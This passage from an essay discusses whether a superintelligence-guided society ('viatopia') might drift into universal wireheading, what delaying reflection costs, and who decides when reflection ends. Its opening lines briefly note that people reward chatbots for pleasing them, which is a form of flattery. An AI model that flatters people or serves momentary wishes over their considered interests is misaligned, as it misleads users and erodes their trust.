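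AI companies already face a small version of this problem, because people often reward a chatbot for pleasing them. Since October 2026, OpenAI's Model Spec, which publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave, has made faithfulness to human intent its foundation. It says that models should serve what people value, and that people's instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of that. Care and human agency are also among its five main values. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to consider people's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and to accept only the kinds of reliance they would endorse on reflection. Both documents govern present models and are not plans for a utopia. They give a chatbot reason to look beyond a person's momentary wishes, but don't settle how a superintelligence should respond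 to lasting ones.

### How an open process could still end in bliss

MacAskill's viatopia is a society on track for the best future, "whatever that might look like". If hedonism is true, the best future may be hedonium. A society that reflected well would then create it, and MacAskill would have to count this as a success.

A viatopia could also end in wireheading by mistake. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026), the forum version of his essay, defines a viatopia more exactly as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best future. A society with a 55 per cent chance of the best future and a 45 per cent chance of permanent, worthless wireheading would qualify.

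People might also choose bliss one by one, without deciding on it together. Suppose 2 per cent of those still living ordinary lives choose a permanent wire each year. If nobody has children, only about 13 per cent of the original population will be left to continue the debate after a century. *Better Futures* lists a similar way to fail, in which competition and selection determine the future without anyone choosing it.

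Selection could work against wireheading. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people who save and have children for the sake of the future may come to outnumber those who don't. Wireheaded people would presumably do neither, so their share of the population could shrink. But selection takes generations, and it would come too late if an early majority had already wireheaded everyone.

Letting people remove their wires would help only if they sometimes wanted to. A stricter rule would interrupt the bliss at intervals and let each person decide again after any craving had passed. People who were truly happy would lose a little pleasure, but that seems justified to find out whether the others were trapped.

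### What waiting costs

About 60 million people die every year, many of them after long illness. A century spent reflecting on the ideal society would be very hard to justify to them if superintelligence could have cured them in the first year. MacAskill estimates elsewhere in *Better Futures* that suffering should count for roughly four to ten times as much as happiness, which makes delay look even worse.

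But a superintelligence could relieve pain while leaving the final goal open, so the objection is much weaker against postponing permanent choices than against postponing relief, where it is strong. CEV's emergency first aid followed the same principle, and MacAskill's list already includes abundance and scientific knowledge. A machine could cure a man's chronic pain now without deciding what his descendants should be doing in a million years. If nothing else worked, it could give him bliss that he was able to leave.

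Some drawbacks would remain. Building superintelligence more slowly, so that people have time to prepare, also delays the cures. Another reader, Tristan Katz, thought the dangers made such a delay the first priority, while MacAskill thinks viatopia should help people choose between speed and caution. The people harmed by caution are mostly ill or old now, while most of those who benefit will live later. A convinced hedonist would add that delay prolongs ordinary happiness when something far better is possible.

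MacAskill suggests that reflection might take little calendar time, because superintelligence could do an enormous amount of thinking quickly. *Better Futures* imagines each person running billions of simulations of themselves, some of which reflect for millions of years. The answer might arrive within a week. But the singer would then have to decide whether to trust a conclusion she hadn't helped reach and perhaps couldn't follow.

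### Who says when reflection is over

Wei Dai, who devised the story of Dr. Evil's trillion copies, objected that people disagree strongly about which arguments are good, and most lack the ability or the philosophical training to reflect well on their values. He thinks people would need a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy that was convincing enough for everybody to accept. Without that, people can't tell a finished reflection from one that has gone wrong.

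Any rule for ending the debate favours somebody. If a simple majority can end it, 51 per cent can choose universal bliss as soon as they have the votes. If ending it takes unanimity, one person can prolong it forever and keep everyone who wants permanent wireheading waiting. MacAskill wants viatopia's institutions to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, but their designers will decide how hard overturning them should be. Mathers also noticed that the essay never mentions concentrated power. A small group that controlled the machines could declare the debate over, whatever the rules were.

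*Better Futures* suggests that a procedure may be easier to agree on early. Nobody yet knows what they will believe after long reflection, so people who will become hedonists and people who will come to oppose hedonism both have reason to accept fair terms now. Once they know which side they are on, they will want terms that favor that side.

People could, for example, agree never to end the debate over the final goal for everyone at once. They would be free to act on their own conclusions as long as they could undo the results, and only irreversible steps would need wide agreement. Someone would still have to judge which steps were irreversible. That judge should probably count a wireheading device as irreversible if nobody who has tried one for a month has ever switched it off, even though users can do so at any time.
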